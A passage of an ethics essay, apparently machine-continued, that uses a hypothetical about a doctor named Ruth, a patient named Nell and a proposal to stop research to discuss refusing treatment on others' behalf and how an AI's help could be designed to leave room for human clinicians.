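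People can also refuse help for themselves. Tom may decide he has had enough treatment, and a respectful helper would accept that. The drug makes Ruth feel unnecessary, but she can't refuse it for Nell on those grounds, just as parents can't refuse a child a life-saving blood transfusion because they object to it themselves.

Nell would also die if the research stopped, as Sparrow proposes, because there would be no drug. But nobody would be refusing her a drug they had, as they would by keeping it in a drawer. Sparrow also has a different reason, which is fear of a power that nobody could hold to account. That might be serious enough to justify giving up a great many cures. Ruth would readily agree that her discomfort at being outdone is not.

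The designers can help Ruth by changing how the AI gives help. It can explain why the drug works, in as much detail as she wants, and leave her free to question it. It can teach her students without pretending to need them. When a patient has to choose between two treatments, it can set out the odds and leave the conversation to Ruth if the patient would rather talk to her. Some patients will prefer that, and others will ask the AI and not come in.
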